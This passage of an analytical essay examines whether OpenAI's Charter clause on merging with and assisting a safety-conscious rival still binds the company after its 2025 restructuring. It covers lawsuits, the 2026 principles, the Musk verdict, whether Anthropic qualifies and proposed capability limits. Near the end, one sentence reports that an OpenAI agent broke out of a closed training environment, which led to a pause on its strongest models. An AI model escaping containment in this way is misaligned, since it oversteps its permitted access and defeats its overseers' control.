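Shareholders could sue on the PBC's behalf if together they owned at least 2 per cent of its shares, which was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation. If OpenAI went public, the threshold would drop to the lower of 2 per cent or $2 million of shares. Whitmer thought the certificate's rule on safety decisions would make such a suit more likely to succeed. The shareholders would still have to persuade the court that continuing to race was a safety issue, and the remedy they sought might reduce the value of their own shares. The nonprofit also owns enough shares to sue, though replacing the directors would be quicker.

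The rival could not demand help, because it is not a party to any of these agreements. The same goes for former employees and members of the public.

### Changing the Charter

OpenAI could avoid all this by rewriting the Charter before a rival qualified. The memorandum lists the changes that need the nonprofit's written approval, including changes to the PBC's mission and governance guidelines, but not changes to the Charter. Charter changes are also not on the list of those that require 21 days' notice to California. Delaware's announcement mentions advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover removing the clause, but Delaware would have to argue that it does.

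Paragraph 4 supports a better argument. In it, the PBC promises to publish the Charter "as published at" OpenAI's web address. This could mean the text that was online in October 2025, in which case OpenAI would break the agreement by deleting the merge-and-assist clause. It could also mean whatever the page contains at a given time, which would let OpenAI replace the Charter with a single sentence and still comply. California would have good reason to insist on the first meaning, since the second would make the condition almost worthless.

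OpenAI could also leave the Charter online but run the company on different principles. It would still be keeping its clear promise to publish the document, so a state that objected would have to rely on the vaguer statement that the PBC "will use" the Charter's principles.

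## Events of 2026: new principles, an old Charter and a closer race

On 26 April 2026, six months after the settlement, OpenAI published a second set of principles and left the Charter online. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles, which are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes the merge-and-assist clause or any other promise to stop competing, and the document does not mention the Charter.

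The closest thing to a replacement for the clause comes under "resilience", where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". He doesn't commit OpenAI to this, as the clause does, and OpenAI would return to its own work afterwards. The passage is broader than the clause in one respect, because an unsolved safety problem could prompt cooperation no matter who was ahead. OpenAI wouldn't have to admit that it was losing or decide whether the other laboratory shared its values.

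Earlier that month Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. He did not connect this to the clause, but someone who shares this view has a reason not to put OpenAI's staff and computing power behind the leading laboratory, however careful it is.

### Which principles govern

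Some readers concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn the clause. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) treated the new principles as an update of the 2018 text and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The Substack commentary *Their principles* (2026) counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in Altman's text, and described the clause as "Gone". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift from the long-term risks of AGI to questions of power and prosperity.

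The reports that OpenAI had deleted the clause were wrong. The clause was still on OpenAI's Charter page, word for word, on 24 June 2026, and nothing suggests that OpenAI has removed it since. OpenAI introduces the Charter there in the present tense, as "the principles we use". But it also still says on the page that it refined its strategy "over the past two years", a phrase from 2018, and that it publishes most of its AI research, which has not been true for years. A visitor could take the page for current policy or for a historical document.

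OpenAI does not appear to have said which set of principles governs if they conflict. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to Altman's. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* gave another list, of three goals that the company prioritises under its mission. The first is to navigate the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment.

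Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If his five principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI broke that promise the day he made it, because he did not explain what had happened to the merge-and-assist clause. If they did not replace it, the clause still stands. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's statement to California in October 2025 that the Charter describes the principles the PBC will use.

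### The end of Microsoft's AGI clause

A different provision about AGI did end that week, which probably added to the confusion. Under a long-standing clause in its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

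On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, whether or not anyone built AGI. Willison took this to mean the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

Microsoft's new terms did not change the merge-and-assist clause, which covers what OpenAI must do if another developer is about to build AGI. Microsoft's own clause was a commercial term about what an investor would lose if OpenAI built AGI. The new terms may even have made the merge-and-assist clause easier to carry out, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI is freer to license its technology to a rival it wants to help.

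The history of Microsoft's clause also suggests that the Charter's merge-and-assist clause would be hard to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, but they could not work with the Charter's definition of AGI and replaced it first with a profit figure and then with a panel. The merge-and-assist clause still relies on the original definition, and OpenAI has never proposed a panel to judge how close a rival is to AGI.

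### The Musk verdict

Jury selection in *Musk v. Altman* began on the same day, 27 April. Musk, who had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for damages and for the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The second request mattered most for the clause because it might have restored the arrangement in which the Charter's principles ranked above profit.

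On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019.

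Both sides then described the result in their own favour. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision "substantive" and said OpenAI is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The jury made no such finding; it never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was right that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

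Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

A win for Musk would probably not have settled whether the clause binds OpenAI either. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. When the judge sent the case to trial in January 2026, she described these terms as "purposes consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By "charter" she may have meant the Charter or the certificate of incorporation. Either way, OpenAI published the Charter after Musk's direct donations had ended, so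 the merge-and-assist clause could hardly have been a condition of them.

When the judge refused to block the restructuring, she called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She also told Musk's lawyers that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial, which kept out much of the reasoning behind the clause.

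### What the states can check

The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from suing. They were not parties to Musk's case, and a refusal to help a qualifying rival would be a new act with its own time limit for suing. They can also rely on the October 2025 settlement.

The Charter was still online in June 2026, so OpenAI was meeting the one clear requirement about it. A state could still ask how the PBC uses the Charter's principles if five others guide its work. OpenAI could reply that the two sets are compatible, and they mostly are, since both oppose concentrated power and include technical work on safety. But Altman's list has no counterpart to the Charter's promise to stop competing, so a state would learn the most by asking about that promise.

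There is no sign that either attorney general has taken public action over the Charter. There is also no clear public confirmation that the PBC has issued its first annual report on the mission, or that the nonprofit has appointed a second director without a PBC seat, which the states required by late October 2026. Like Zico Kolter, that director could vote on helping a rival without also owing a duty to balance shareholders' interests. The two could not outvote the other directors, but they could put the question on the agenda.

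A stock-market listing might force OpenAI to say more clearly than it has told the states whether the clause still binds it. Parekh (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s ‘Trillion AIs’ Future, as Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic filed to go public in late October. A company selling shares to the public must disclose material risks to investors, and a promise to stop competing and help a competitor seems to be one. If OpenAI left the clause out of a prospectus, it would be hard to believe that its directors felt bound by it.

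### Does Anthropic qualify?

For years the clause was easy to keep because OpenAI was usually in front. But on 17 November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...".

Second place in a ranking of released models is weak evidence that OpenAI is losing a race to AGI. The ranking can change with the next release, and laboratories don't release some of their strongest models. Live Science (September 2026) also reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that month. Altman mentioned the result at the UN Security Council in September, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies are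 better described as close. A narrow lead would satisfy "before we do" on the reading that best fits the clause's purpose.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved much closer to the Charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, then thirteen months away, at over 50 per cent, with a provisional figure of 65 per cent (Digg, November 2026, "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot"). But Legg's term is less demanding than the Charter's. A system could meet it by doing roughly the thinking that a typical person can do, without outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

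Legg's figure also covers all developers combined, while the clause is about one project. For Anthropic to have a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI first by the end of 2027, it would have to account for more than three-quarters of Legg's 65 per cent. That is a lot to claim when OpenAI and Google are both in contention. But "success" in the Charter could mean building AGI, whether first or not. Several laboratories could each have a better-than-even chance of that, since they use similar methods and tend to advance together. On this reading, and with the Charter's full two years, an OpenAI director who accepted Legg's estimate could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was at or near the threshold, and would probably have to conclude the same about OpenAI.

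Whether Anthropic is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" is more contentious. In its favour, OpenAI's board considered merging with it in 2023, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unfettered access to its models for military use. Desmarais recounts that the government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the military. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose business over a principle. That doesn't prove it is careful about AGI in particular, and someone who thinks an elected government should decide how its military uses AI might count the episode against Anthropic.

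In November 2026, Axios reported in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will" that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. A week earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026)). If Anthropic did want to hand control to AI, OpenAI would have a serious new reason to call it misaligned, because few values matter more in an AGI developer than its view of who should be in charge afterwards.

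But the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI" (November 2026) reports that Amodei called the suggestion that he favours surrendering human free will "absurd" and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. It says he also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The views of some employees are weak evidence of what a company will do, and OpenAI is badly placed to judge them impartially because it is the company that would have to stop competing.

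A stronger objection is that Anthropic is racing too. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the deep split between the two companies has led to something like a race to build ever more powerful models. A laboratory that helps drive a race may not deserve to be called safety-conscious. But the clause was written for a race, and applying this test strictly would probably exclude any project close enough to AGI to trigger it.

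On balance, Anthropic is a plausible but not a clear candidate. OpenAI's directors could in good faith decline to apply the clause because Anthropic's lead is small and the forecasts are uncertain. They would find it harder to defend refusing even to consider the question, and OpenAI has given no public sign of considering it.

### Competition under shared limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a different answer to the danger of a race. They wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Under their proposal, laboratories would keep competing but agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as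 safety methods improved.

The clause would deal with a race by removing one competitor, whereas this proposal would slow them all down. In a crowded field the proposal is better in principle, because a limit that everyone observed would give time to whichever developer was ahead. It also avoids having to choose a winner, which OpenAI would find hard to do fairly.

The proposed limits depend on everyone agreeing, whereas the merge-and-assist clause needs only OpenAI's agreement and, for assistance, that of the rival it wants to help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen if one did not. Until there is an agreement, OpenAI and its competitors are free to go as fast as they like.

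OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes slow down alone. In September, after one of its AI agents broke out of a closed training environment, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. Both the pause and the pledge weaken the claim that a company with ordinary shareholders can never put safety ahead of its position in the race. But OpenAI paused because its own system was dangerous, and it meant to resume. The merge-and-assist clause would require it to stop, possibly for good, because someone else was ahead, even if its own models were behaving perfectly.

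Altman and Brockman's argument about concentrated power is the best reason yet for not carrying out the clause. If OpenAI put its resources behind Anthropic, one company would have the combined strength of the two leaders, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's principle against concentrating power. But OpenAI made both promises in the same 2018 document, so it presumably thought that helping a suitable rival was compatible with avoiding undue concentration. The condition that the rival be value-aligned was meant to exclude one that would abuse its lead.

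The proposal could also help fix the clause. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores. If every laboratory did the same, outsiders could at least see who was ahead. But perplexity does not measure whether a system can outperform people at most economically valuable work, so someone would still have to judge how close the leader was to AGI.

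Supporting shared limits does not require OpenAI to give up the clause. It could seek an agreement with other laboratories and still promise to stop competing with a careful rival if the talks failed.
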